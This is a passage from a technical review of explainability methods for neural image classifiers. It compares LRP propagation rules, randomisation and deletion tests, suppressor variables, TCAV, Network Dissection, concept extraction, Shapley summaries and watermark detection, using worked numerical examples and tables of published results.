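The propagation rule is one such choice. Gibaru and Nyiri make the choice explicit by deriving the LRP rules from entropic optimal transport, the mathematics of moving a quantity from one place to another while staying close to a reference pattern. Here the quantity is relevance, which flows from the output to the inputs, and all the relevance that enters a hidden unit must leave it.

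Let $p_{ij}$ be the share of unit $j$'s relevance that a flow sends to unit $i$ below, and let $q_{ij}$ be the share in the reference pattern. If no shares are negative, LRP's flow is the one that minimises the relative entropy:

$$\sum_j R_j \sum_i p_{ij} \log \frac{p_{ij}}{q_{ij}}$$

The inner sum is zero if the shares match the reference and positive otherwise. Suppose a unit with relevance 8 receives contributions of 3 and 1, so the reference shares are 0.75 and 0.25. Dividing the relevance into 6 and 2 gives an inner sum of 0, while dividing it into 4 and 4 gives 0.14.

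Using only the positive contributions as the reference produces the z-plus rule. Using all contributions with their signs produces LRP-0, although this requires an extended definition of relative entropy. The minimum is zero for every valid reference, so it can't be used to rank the rules. Gibaru and Nyiri therefore state that their theorem does not single out one reference or guarantee a faithful explanation.

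They compared the rules on VGG-16. The deletion score in the table is the area between two curves, one for blurring the least relevant patches first and one for blurring the most relevant first, so higher is better. The last column gives the correlation between the heatmaps for the network's two highest-scoring classes, ignoring signs. A correlation of 1 means both heatmaps rank the pixels in the same order.

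| Rule | Output absorbed by biases | Deletion score | Share of relevance on the animal | Correlation between two classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 92% | 0.053 | 0.736 | 0.76 |
| z-plus | 16% | 0.431 | 0.816 | 1.00 |
| alpha-beta (α = 2, β = 1) | 32% | 0.431 | 0.855 | 1.00 |
| Random heatmap | – | −0.001 | 0.577 | – |

The z-plus and alpha-beta rules scored best on deletion but ranked the pixels almost identically for both classes. LRP-0 distinguished the classes better, but its deletion score was barely above a random heatmap's. Averaging z-plus heatmaps can therefore show which parts of an image a network relies on, but may show little about why it scored one class above another.

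Versions of a rule that share a name can give different results. Suppose a unit with relevance 12 has only positive contributions. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, common software passes on 24, because there are no negative contributions through which to subtract 12. Gibaru and Nyiri's version of the rule passes on 12.

The results also depend on the network. In ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer image classifier whose hidden activations can be negative, z-plus typically lost 45% of the output. LRP-0 was no longer equivalent to gradient times input, and it had a much higher deletion score (0.216 against 0.063). Repeating a summary with several rules shows whether a finding depends on the rule, but agreement is weak evidence if the rules share a bias.

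### Randomisation tests

An explanation of what a network has learned should change if the network has learned something else. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests based on this idea. The first replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back towards the input. The second trains a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised them, then compares its explanations with those of a network trained on the true labels.

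Gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed when the weights were random, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, which has no trained weights.

Gradient times input gave mixed results. The outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmap after several parts of the network had been given random weights, but the signs changed almost immediately and the correlation with the original heatmap fell to zero. Summaries that use the mean absolute relevance discard the signs, which were the part of the heatmap most sensitive to the network's weights.

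Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that several LRP rules also fail and explained why. The z-plus rule multiplies the relevances by a matrix of non-negative numbers at each layer. Multiplying many such matrices usually produces a matrix of rank one, which turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector. The choice of class then changes only the overall strength of the heatmap, and normalising the heatmap removes that difference.

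As an example, suppose every layer has two units. The first passes 70% of its relevance to the first unit below and 30% to the second, while the second passes on 40% and 60%. One class starts with all its relevance on the first unit, and another starts with all of it on the second:

| Layers passed | Relevances for class 1 | Relevances for class 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1 | 0.70, 0.30 | 0.40, 0.60 |
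| 2 | 0.61, 0.39 | 0.52, 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.572, 0.428 | 0.570, 0.430 |

After five layers, the explanations are almost the same. Negative shares can prevent this. If each unit passed on 200% and −100% instead, every layer would triple the difference between the two classes. But errors can grow in the same way, which helps explain why LRP-0 heatmaps are noisy.

Sixt and colleagues found this loss of class information in real networks. On a picture of a cat and a dog, the z-plus heatmaps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles Spaniel" were virtually identical in VGG-16. Starting the backward pass from random relevances also produced nearly the same heatmap each time. The alpha-beta rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ had the same problem, but LRP-0 did not.

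Using LRP-0 in the upper layers and an alpha-beta rule in the lower layers only partly fixed the heatmaps' lack of dependence on the class. In VGG-16, the class could affect how strongly broad areas of the image lit up, but not the details within them. In ResNet-50, the heatmaps were still nearly independent of the class.

Relevances in a late hidden layer should be less affected, because the backward pass has applied z-plus only a few times by then. This favours summaries of hidden units over summaries of pixels, although the comparison of rules for PCX showed that the choice of rule still matters for hidden units. The problem is more likely to affect the Breakout study because it used the positive-only rule throughout. Its curves are better evidence of which objects the network relied on than of why it preferred one action to another.

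### What randomisation leaves unchanged

In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022), Binder, Weber and colleagues defend methods that score poorly on randomisation tests. Several of them had helped to develop LRP. They don't dispute that an explanation should depend on the weights, but they argue that a larger change in the explanation when the weights are randomised is not necessarily better.

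One reason is that the usual similarity measure is close to zero for two unrelated random heatmaps, so a method that ignored the network and drew random dots would pass easily. This gives noisy methods such as plain gradients an advantage.

The other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If a lower layer does not respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above it can make the lake relevant. Strongly active units also tend to remain important. If activations in one group of units are at least ten times higher than in another group of the same size, and the weights above them are random, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of contributing more to a positive output than the stronger one.

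Randomising a layer may barely affect a network's output if skip connections carry activations past that layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues showed this for ResNet-34, where the class scores before and after randomisation were clearly correlated. In such cases, a faithful explanation should also stay largely the same.

Binder and colleagues conclude that randomising a network's weights can show whether an explanation depends on them at all, but should not be used to rank the methods that pass this test. This is a convincing objection to ranking methods by similarity scores, but it doesn't address the finding about the cat and the dog. That finding involved no random weights, and Gibaru and Nyiri's comparison of classes supports it.

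The outcome also depends on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) placed two objects in each image and trained networks to classify only one of them. There, even Guided Backpropagation highlighted the right object and produced different heatmaps for a random network. A method can therefore appear insensitive to the network's weights because an ordinary photograph contains only one object worth highlighting. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (2025) interprets such heatmaps as showing the input information a network uses, rather than a score for each input.

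### Suppressor variables

A network can use a feature that is unrelated to the label. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example. The label is a signal of 1 or −1. The first input is the signal plus noise, and the second is the noise alone. The best model subtracts the second from the first, $y = x_1 - x_2$, which recovers the signal exactly. The second input is called a suppressor because it removes noise but carries no information about the label by itself.

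With noise of 3 or −3, there are four possible samples:

| Signal | Noise | x1 | x2 | Relevance of x1 | Relevance of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | −3 |
| 1 | −3 | −2 | −3 | −2 | 3 |
| −1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2 | −3 |
| −1 | −3 | −4 | −3 | −4 | 3 |

Both inputs have a mean absolute relevance of 3, so a summary would make them look equally important.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) argues that this problem undermines many uses of explanations. In its example, a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Since normal blood pressure depends on age, a good model may use age to adjust the reading. A doctor who saw high relevance for age could wrongly conclude that the model treated age as a sign of the disease. Likewise, high relevance for gender or skin colour could mean that a model was correcting for it. The objection also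 applies to SHAP, LIME and Integrated Gradients.

Whether this is an error depends on the question being asked. *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) distinguishes a feature's influence on the model from its statistical relation to the target. The model in the example uses $x_2$, and LRP correctly shows this. It is a mistake to read relevance as a relation to the label, though a tempting one when researchers use LRP to look for signs of disease or for shortcuts.

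Averaging signed relevances within each class can help. The two inputs have mean relevances of 1 and 0 when the signal is 1, and −1 and 0 when it is −1. In a linear model, a feature that is independent of the label has the same mean relevance in every class. This may not hold in a nonlinear network, because a feature's effect can change from input to input.

Another remedy is to calculate the covariance between each input and the output. This is 1 for $x_1$ and 0 for the suppressor, $x_2$, so the suppressor is excluded. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extended this idea to single predictions of nonlinear models. Its method, PatternLocal, approximates the model near one input with a linear model, then corrects the linear model's weights. It gave fewer false attributions than other methods on XAI-TRIS, a benchmark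 with known answers.

*cc-Shapley* (2026) points out that examining each feature separately has its own weakness, because some features are informative only in combination. In the example, $x_2 = 3$ reveals nothing about the signal by itself, but together with $x_1 = 4$ it shows that the signal is 1. *cc-Shapley* therefore proposes using causal knowledge about the data, which is seldom available for the pixels of a photograph.

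### Deletion tests and unnatural inputs

Deletion tests can't settle the dispute about suppressors. In the model above, removing the suppressor $x_2$ raises the mean squared error from 0 to 9, and removing the informative input $x_1$ raises it to 10, so the test rates them as almost equally important. Wilming and colleagues proved that, in a more general linear model, a deletion test assigns the suppressor some importance whenever the noise in the two inputs is correlated, although the informative input consistently scored higher in their calculations.

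A second problem is that the score may fall because the image is unnatural rather than because evidence was lost. The result also depends on the replacement value. In the two-input network with input (1, 2), replacing $x_1$ with 0 lowers the output by 1, but replacing it with 3 leaves the output at 5.

Binder and colleagues used blurred patches to keep colours realistic, but acknowledge that the altered images are still partly implausible. Sixt and colleagues discuss another solution, ROAR, which also deletes the features from the training images and retrains the network. Retraining makes the gaps familiar, but the test then measures a new network instead of the original one. ROAR also failed to separate Guided Backpropagation from Integrated Gradients, since both did worse than random rankings.

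Gibaru and Nyiri note that their deletion tests favour heatmaps that cover the whole object. A heatmap can therefore score well and still be nearly the same for two classes. Deletion tests are useful for rejecting heatmaps that do no better than random ones, but a high score does not prove that an explanation is specific to the class.

### Manipulated explanations

Barely visible changes to an image can give it a false heatmap, as with the Tibetan terriers in the PRCA experiment. Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues showed this for several methods, including LRP, in *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame* (2019). They traced the problem to the strong curvature of the network's output as a function of its input, and found that replacing ReLUs with a smoother function made explanations harder to manipulate.

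Small accidental changes affect heatmaps less, but the size of the effect still depends on the propagation rule. When Gibaru and Nyiri added noise with a standard deviation of 0.00001 to photographs, the LRP-0 heatmaps typically changed by 1.5%, compared with 0.06 to 0.11% for z-plus and two related rules. The noise switched a few ReLUs on or off, which can make LRP-0 relevance scores jump even though the network's output doesn't.

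Manipulating a few images would hardly change an average over thousands, though it could create a small cluster. Someone who controls the network is a greater threat. Sixt and colleagues cite researchers who altered a network's Grad-CAM explanations at will by making small changes to its architecture, and others who built a biased classifier whose bias LIME and SHAP did not reveal. Such a change would affect every explanation in the same way, so averaging would not reveal it.

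### An impossibility result

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at questions such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. The result holds for sufficiently flexible models, including neural networks. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and linear if its scores for the sum of two models are the sums of its scores for each. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

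Two networks with one input show the difficulty:

- $f(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$
- $g(x) = 6\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 8\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 1)$

The functions $f$ and $g$ both equal 0 at $x = 0$ and 4 at $x = 2$, so any complete method with a baseline of zero gives the input $x = 2$ a score of 4 for both. But raising $x$ slightly above 2 raises $f$ and lowers $g$.

The theorem does not cover LRP as a whole. LRP-0 is linear in ReLU networks, but it is not complete when they have biases. In the example, it assigns the input a relevance of 4 for $f$ and −4 for $g$, and the remaining 8 goes to the bias in $g$. The z-plus rule is not linear because it drops negative contributions. It still assigns the input 4 for both $f$ and $g$, so it makes the same mistake even though the theorem does not cover it.

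Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then answering it by running the model on suitable inputs. In the example, evaluating both networks at $x = 2.1$ is enough.

### Checks that make a finding credible

A relevance summary is best treated as a source of hypotheses that researchers can test in this direct way.

**Silencing the units** that a summary picks out tests whether the network needs them. If it does, the effect should be larger than that of silencing the same number of random units, as it was for the in-context heads in Llama. A small effect is ambiguous, because other units may compensate or the network may use other evidence, as in the watermark ablation on the safe. Gibaru and Nyiri traced the relevance of animals' heads to particular channels of VGG-16 with almost no rounding error, but they stress that this does not test the channels' causal effect.

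**Editing inputs** tests a feature without changing the network. Adding the feature to images of other classes is especially informative. For example, adding a source tag to an image of a car made the horse classifier label it a horse. Editing a suppressor, a feature that doesn't itself predict the label in the data, can also change the output, so a changed output shows only that the network responds to the feature.

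Planted artefacts provide a known answer against which to test a summary. The test also needs a control, such as the second network in the CRP user study, for which the border did not predict the class, because only a control reveals false alarms. A summary that reveals a coloured digit or a black border may still miss a subtler artefact.

Testing on held-out data helps avoid selecting units by luck. Suppose 512 channels all have a true relevance of zero, and the noise in each mean is 0.2. The highest of the 512 means will be about 0.6 on average, which could be mistaken for a real effect. On new samples, that channel's mean will usually be close to zero.

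New samples from the same source can't show how a network behaves on data from other sources. In the two-input network, $h_2$ is inactive whenever $x_2$ is at least four times $x_1$. If a dataset contained only such inputs, $h_2$ would receive zero relevance under every rule, both on the full dataset and on any held-out part of it. Testing on data from another hospital, camera or period can reveal units and shortcuts that the original data never activated.

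## What relevance summaries show that other global methods do not

A relevance summary measures how much each part of a network contributed to the network's output scores on a particular dataset. Most other global methods measure something else, such as whether a score would rise if a concept were stronger, or which labelled concept a unit matches. The results can look contradictory, because a concept may rank first by one measure and last by another on the same images.

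### Sensitivity and contribution

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV). The analyst collects pictures of a concept, such as stripes, and a set of random pictures. As in ClArC, a linear classifier trained on their activations in one layer gives a concept activation vector $v$. If $g(x)$ is the gradient of the class score with respect to the layer's activations, the sensitivity to the concept and the TCAV score for the images $X_k$ of class $k$ are:

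$$S_v(x) = g(x)^\top v \qquad\qquad \mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S_v(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|}$$

The TCAV score is the share of images whose class score would rise if the activations moved slightly in the direction of the concept. The relevance of the same direction follows from the formula for subspaces. With LRP-0 in a ReLU network, the context vector equals the gradient, so:

$$R_v(x) = (v^\top a(x)) \, S_v(x)$$

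Relevance is therefore sensitivity multiplied by how strongly the concept is present. The two can differ greatly over a dataset. Suppose a concept unit has a gradient of 0.5 on each of 100 images, but is active on only five of them, with an activation of 8 each time. Its relevance is 4 on those five images and 0 on the rest:

| Summary | Value |
|---|---|
| TCAV score | 1.0 |
| Mean sensitivity | 0.5 |
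| Share of images with the concept | 5% |
| Mean relevance | 0.2 |
| Mean relevance where the concept is present | 4 |

The mean relevance of 0.2 is the right measure of what the unit contributed to the scores on these 100 images, but the TCAV score is more useful for predicting what would happen if the concept appeared in images that lack it. If the unit detected a watermark, the positive gradients suggest that pasting the watermark onto the other 95 images would raise their scores. A gradient only describes very small changes, so confirming this prediction requires adding the watermark. A ranking by mean relevance could easily place this unit too low to be noticed.

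TCAV also ignores the size of the effect. If the sensitivity is 0.1 on 60 images and −5 on the other 40, the TCAV score is 0.6, although the mean sensitivity is −1.94. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark for language models, therefore uses the sensitivities themselves instead of counting their signs.

Counting signs is least stable in the layer just before the output. The class score there is a weighted sum of the activations, so the gradient is the same for every image and the TCAV score can only be 0 or 1. With weights of (2, −1), the concept vector (0.450, 0.893) has a sensitivity of 0.007 and a TCAV score of 1. Retraining the linear classifier on different random images might give (0.440, 0.898), with a sensitivity of −0.018 and a score of 0. *$\alpha$-TCAV* (2026) also attributes large variance in TCAV scores to this all-or-nothing count. Averaging over several concept vectors helps, but takes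 more computation.

Even a random set of pictures produces a concept vector, so Kim and colleagues typically train 500 vectors with different random pictures and test whether the mean score differs from 0.5. *Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a version that compares the scores with those of vectors trained only on random pictures, whose mean score is often very close to 0.5. In one layer of GoogleNet, "dotted" had a high score for zebras, and the significance test correctly eliminated it.

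Recent work still mixes up the two quantities. *Beyond Heatmaps* (2026) ranks concepts by the size of the gradient of the class probability, but describes the ranking as "how much each concept contributes". For the unit in the table, that ranking would use 0.5 for every image, including the 95 in which the concept was absent.

### What a unit matches and what excites it

Network Dissection labels units by comparing their activations with pictures in which people have marked the objects, parts, materials and textures. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, assembled a dataset called Broden for this purpose. For each unit $k$, they find the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions. The positions above this level form a mask $M_k$, which they compare with the area $L_c$ of each labelled concept:

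$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

A unit counts as a detector of its best-matching concept if this ratio exceeds 0.04. Suppose the mask covers 100 pixels, stripes cover 300, and 60 pixels belong to both. The ratio is 60/340, or 0.18, so the unit counts as a stripe detector. It would still qualify with an overlap of only 16 pixels, although 84% of its strongest responses would be outside the stripes.

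People judged the automatic labels descriptive for 71% of the interpretable units in AlexNet's last convolutional layer, compared with 91% for labels written by humans. In the first layer, they judged only 37% of the automatic labels descriptive, partly because Broden has few suitable names for simple patterns.

Network Dissection needs only a forward pass, with no gradients or training, so it gives a unit the same label whichever class score the analyst is interested in. In the two-output version of the small network, $h_2$ supports $y'$ and counts against $y$, but its label would be the same for both. Relevance adds the sign and size of the unit's effect on each class.

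Bau and colleagues also provide some support for analysing single channels. They applied a random rotation to the 256 channels of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, which mixes the channels but keeps all the information. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%, so channels are much easier to name than random directions. The experiment did not compare channels with directions chosen for their relevance.

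Feature visualisation starts from random noise instead of existing pictures and repeatedly changes the pixels to increase a unit's activation. Unconstrained, this produces mostly meaningless high-frequency patterns, so researchers penalise noise, shift the image slightly between steps or use a model of what natural images look like. According to *Feature Visualization* (2017), the main advantage over dataset examples is that optimisation separates what causes a unit to respond from what merely accompanies the cause. In one case, a single optimised image suggested that a unit detected dogs' heads, but a varied set of optimised images suggested that it detected fur texture. Dataset examples supported this second interpretation and included a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

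People predict a unit's behaviour better from natural images than from synthetic ones. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) asked people which of two pictures would activate a channel strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time after seeing synthetic images and 92% after seeing natural ones. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) offer a possible reason in *Don't trust your eyes*. A good visualisation of "cat" should activate much the same units as photographs of cats, but they found that networks process synthetic images largely along different paths from natural ones. Relevance summaries avoid this problem because they use the activations that real inputs produce, but they cannot reveal a response to something that the dataset does not contain.

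### Concepts found by clustering and factorisation

Several methods find concepts without labels by looking for recurring patterns in a layer's activations. Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, describe them all as approximating the matrix of activations $A$ by a product:

$$A \approx U V^\top$$

Each column of $V$ is a concept, and each row of $U$ gives the strength of every concept in one sample. Automatic Concept Extraction (ACE) cuts images into segments and groups their activations with k-means, so each segment has exactly one concept. CRAFT uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds activations only by adding concepts. For example, with concepts (1, 0) and (1, 1), the activations (7, 1) are six times the first concept plus the second. A sparse autoencoder fits the same formula,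 with a network computing $U$.

Fel and colleagues compared three methods of extraction on ten ImageNet classes. The results for the last layer of ResNet50 were:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Share of concepts with zero strength | Change between data subsets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |
| Non-negative factorisation | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |

PCA reproduced the activations best, but its concepts changed most when the data changed. Fel and colleagues prefer non-negative factorisation as a compromise. These comparisons don't measure whether the network uses the concepts. A grass concept may help reconstruct the activations for pictures of St Bernards, even if the network could recognise the dogs without it. So all these methods need a second step that scores how important each concept is to the network's output.

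ACE uses TCAV for this step, and CRAFT uses Sobol indices, which measure how much of the variation in the output comes from a concept when the analyst randomly weakens all the concepts. Fel and colleagues show that many importance measures coincide in the layer just before the output. Suppose the class score there has weights of (1, 2). For the activations (7, 1), it is 7 + 2 = 9, leaving out the bias:

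| | Concept (1, 0) | Concept (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | 6 | 1 |
| Gradient | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient times strength | 6 | 3 |
| Fall in score when removed | 6 | 3 |
| Sobol index | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The first concept has the largest contribution, but the second has the largest gradient. Concept removal, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and LRP-0 all rank the concepts by contribution here. RISE, which averages the output over randomly masked inputs, gives the same ranking after rescaling. Fel and colleagues prove that these rankings are optimal for concept deletion and insertion tests in this layer, though they do not discuss LRP-0 separately. The Sobol index happens to agree in this example, but it measures variance and discards the sign, so it would still be 0.8 if the first concept contributed −6.

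LRP therefore has no advantage over simple removal in the last hidden layer. Any advantage has to come from earlier layers, where the rest of the network is nonlinear and the measures give different results. Fel and colleagues found that both extraction and importance scores generally improved towards the output, which favours using the last layer, where the choice of measure matters least. However, the last layer is not always the best place to look for an artefact. In *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, correcting the jigsaw pattern worked best at the input.

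These scores can also be summarised without averaging. Fel and colleagues calculate a concept's prevalence, the share of a class's images in which it is the most important concept, and its reliability, the network's accuracy on those images. For lemons, the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of images. Piles of round, yellow objects were much less reliable, with an accuracy of 40%. Fel and colleagues also map images with similar importance scores, which separates different strategies for recognising the same class, much like SpRAy and PCX. Methods other than LRP can therefore reveal prediction strategies, because this ability comes from having a contribution for each concept in each image. A single TCAV score for the whole class does not provide this.

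### Multi-dimensional concepts

Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD) allows a concept to occupy a subspace instead of a single direction. It groups activation vectors so that each group lies close to its own subspace, and one more subspace holds what the concepts do not cover. MCD splits the last hidden layer's activations into one part per subspace and multiplies each part by the output weights, so that the contributions add up to the class score. If the subspaces are orthogonal, these contributions equal the relevances that the DRSA formula gives in that layer with LRP-0. MCD chooses its subspaces using only activations, while DRSA also takes their effect on the output into account.

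At the CVPR conference in 2025, Grobrügge, Kühl and colleagues, in *Towards Human-Understandable Multi-Dimensional Concept Discovery*, proposed HU-MCD, which first cuts pictures into meaningful regions with the Segment Anything Model. They tested it with 41 participants. Each saw a picture with one highlighted region and five groups of examples, and had to decide which group the region belonged to:

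| Method | Correct choices | Concepts rated recognisable |
|---|---|---|
| HU-MCD | 70% | 67% |
| ACE | 43% | 46% |
| MCD | 31% | 50% |

Many of MCD's concepts were recognisable but too similar for participants to tell apart. Thus, even when contributions add up exactly, people may not understand the concepts, and the same applies to relevance. The study excluded people who scored below chance (20%), so its percentages may be somewhat too high for people in general.

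HU-MCD also did better than ACE and MCD when Grobrügge and colleagues removed or inserted regions in order of importance. One of its concepts for the tailed frog consisted of human hands, a plausible shortcut that nobody had labelled. HU-MCD's importance scores require a layer followed only by linear operations, or a linear approximation of the layers above. LRP has no such requirement, so it can score the same subspace in an earlier layer, although its scores depend on the propagation rules.

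### Comparing the importance scores alone

The HU-MCD experiment changed both the concepts and the way of scoring them, so it is unclear which change helped. *FaCT* (2025) keeps the concepts fixed, ranks them by different importance measures, and records how the class score and accuracy fall as they are removed in each order. Ranking by contribution produced a sharper fall than ranking by gradients or Sobol indices. This is the cleanest evidence that contribution is the better measure of what a network used, but the experiment used B-cos networks, which are designed so that the output can be divided exactly among the inputs. Ordinary networks don't allow this, and LRP's approximation might not do as well.

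Deletion tests are popular partly because there is no independent record of the right answer. *CE-FAM* (2025) states that the true contributions of concepts are unavailable and evaluates its estimated contributions on example images. For language models, *LIBERTy* (2026) instead measures the effects of concepts with counterfactual texts, in which a concept has been changed. It notes that in CEBaB, many popular methods estimated such effects no better than a simple baseline that matched texts by their concepts. A relevance summary for a language model should beat the same baseline before anyone reads it as a causal effect.

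The choice of output matters as much as the choice of measure. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) explains the difference between two class scores. If cardboard texture adds 5 to both the "carton" and "crate" scores, it is important for each class but has no effect on the choice between them. LRP can also start from a difference of scores, but a summary that starts from the "carton" score alone would rank cardboard texture near the top.

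### Shapley summaries and sparse autoencoders

The Shapley value of a feature is the average change in the output from adding that feature, taken over every order in which the features could be added. Features not yet added keep a baseline value. In the two-input network with a baseline of zero, the outputs for (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 2) are 0, 0, 4 and 5. Adding $x_1$ first changes the output by 0, and adding it second changes it by 1, so its Shapley value is 0.5. The Shapley value of $x_2$ is 4.5.

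A global summary averages these values, or their absolute values, over a dataset. The mean absolute Shapley values over the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) are 0.375 for $x_1$ and 3.375 for $x_2$, while LRP-0 gives 0 and 3.75. Only the Shapley summary therefore shows that the network uses $x_1$.

This makes Shapley summaries a good choice for tables with few columns, but the number of combinations doubles with each feature. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so larger problems require approximations. The values also depend on the baseline, and replacing features with baseline values can create unnatural inputs. Averaging Shapley values by pixel across photographs has the same alignment problem as averaging heatmaps. Calculating Shapley values for concepts inside the network is one way to avoid this problem. CE-FAM describes a method called WWW that does this approximately, but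 only for concepts in the last block of a ResNet50.

Sparse autoencoders address the separate problem of finding suitable units. An attribution graph then shows how the resulting features led to one output. Its nodes are input tokens, active features and the output, and its links are contributions like those CircuitLens traces between features. Extra nodes represent whatever the learned features do not reproduce.

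An attribution graph is thus close to a CRP composition graph, but with different units. Both cover only one input, whereas RelP's circuits of sparse autoencoder features are computed from averages over many prompts.

Learned features still need names, and *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) uses GPT-4.1 to name features from image classifiers based on pictures with highlighted areas. For one feature, highlighting the skin around a mole probably introduced faint artefacts that influenced the name. The study annotates about 1,000 images per concept to build its model. It also annotates the test set to check whether the concepts are learnable, but acknowledges that these labels are not ground truth.

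### Searching for an unlabelled watermark

Suppose an analyst wants to know whether an image classifier relies on a watermark, but nobody has labelled the watermark or even noticed it. The methods differ in what they need and in how they could fail:

| Method | Needs | Returns | How it can miss the watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Concept pictures, random pictures, gradients, a linear classifier | Share of a class's images with positive sensitivity | Nobody supplies pictures of watermarks |
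| Network Dissection | Pictures with labelled pixels; no gradients or training | Best-matching label for each unit | There is no label for it to match |
| Feature visualisation | Gradients; no pictures or training | Synthetic images for a unit or class | The lettering may look like ordinary texture |
| ACE and CRAFT | Class images, clustering or factorisation; gradients for ACE, many model runs for CRAFT | Concepts with example patches and importance scores | A small mark may not form its own concept |
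| MCD | Class images, clustering, output weights | Subspaces whose contributions add up to the score | The mark may share a subspace with valid features |
| Shapley summaries | A baseline and many model runs; no labels or gradients | Mean contribution of each feature | The mark may cover different pixels in each photograph |
| Sparse autoencoders with attribution graphs | Many activations, training, gradients | Learned features and their links in one prediction | No feature may represent it, or the chosen input may lack it |
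| Relevance summaries | A dataset and a backward pass per explained score; no labels | Mean contributions, clusters or prototypes | It may be rare, weakly relevant or absent from the dataset |

The last five methods can draw attention to the watermark without a label for it, but none can identify it as a watermark. Relevance summaries have the advantage that even a small mark can stand out if the network gives it enough weight, as the source tag on the horse pictures did. A person still has to look at the right cluster and recognise what its images have in common.

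Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, give reasons to doubt that people would do so. They trained some networks to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as defective if adding the signal changed its prediction to the associated class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if no signal did so more than 10% of the time.

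When networks were trained to estimate age from hand X-rays, the gradient heatmaps of a network that relied on the tag had a similarity of 0.65, on tagged images, to an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. The heatmaps of a sound network, which ignored the tag, scored 0.56, so an analyst could easily have suspected both networks. The methods also struggled with the blurred background, even when the analyst knew about it.

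In a separate test, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a classifier of dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Half the conditions included a warning about possible spurious signals. The table shows the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Defective network, no warning | Defective network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
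| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only TCAV users who had received a warning clearly rejected the defective network. However, they also rated the sound network lower than SmoothGrad users did, and both groups rated the two networks one point apart. TCAV may therefore have done better partly because it made people more cautious.

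The study did not test LRP or any method that clusters explanations, so it isn't direct evidence against relevance summaries. One of its tests also used only images without the spurious signal, and no relevance summary can show the contribution of a watermark that isn't in the images. The successful searches with SpRAy and PCX all depended on the artefact being present in the data.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this conclusion, reporting that explanations contain a significant amount of information about unknown spurious signals. The numbers from Adebayo and colleagues are compatible with that. On X-rays without the tag, gradient heatmaps from the defective and sound networks had a similarity of only 0.37, weak by the study's own standard. But an analyst cannot tell from this difference which network is defective or why. Clustering narrows the search by showing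 groups of images to inspect, though Delzer and Bender found this difficult even when they knew what to look for.

### Concepts named in advance

TCAV is usually the better tool when the analyst already has a concept in mind. The analyst gets a direct answer with a significance test, and doesn't have to work out which units represent the concept. For example, feature visualisation had produced a synthetic dumbbell with an arm attached, which suggested that GoogleNet associated dumbbells with arms. Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures per concept to confirm this with TCAV.

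"Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution" also tested TCAV in a case where the right answer was roughly known. Captions were written on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers, and four networks were trained with different proportions of wrong captions. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions showed how much it relied on the image itself, and the TCAV scores closely followed this accuracy. When 50 people used heatmaps to judge whether the image or the caption mattered more to a network, they were right only 52% of the time, barely better than guessing. They saw four heatmaps at a time, made with Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Since the captions were always at the bottom, averaging the relevance in that area over the whole dataset would have given a fairer comparison with TCAV.

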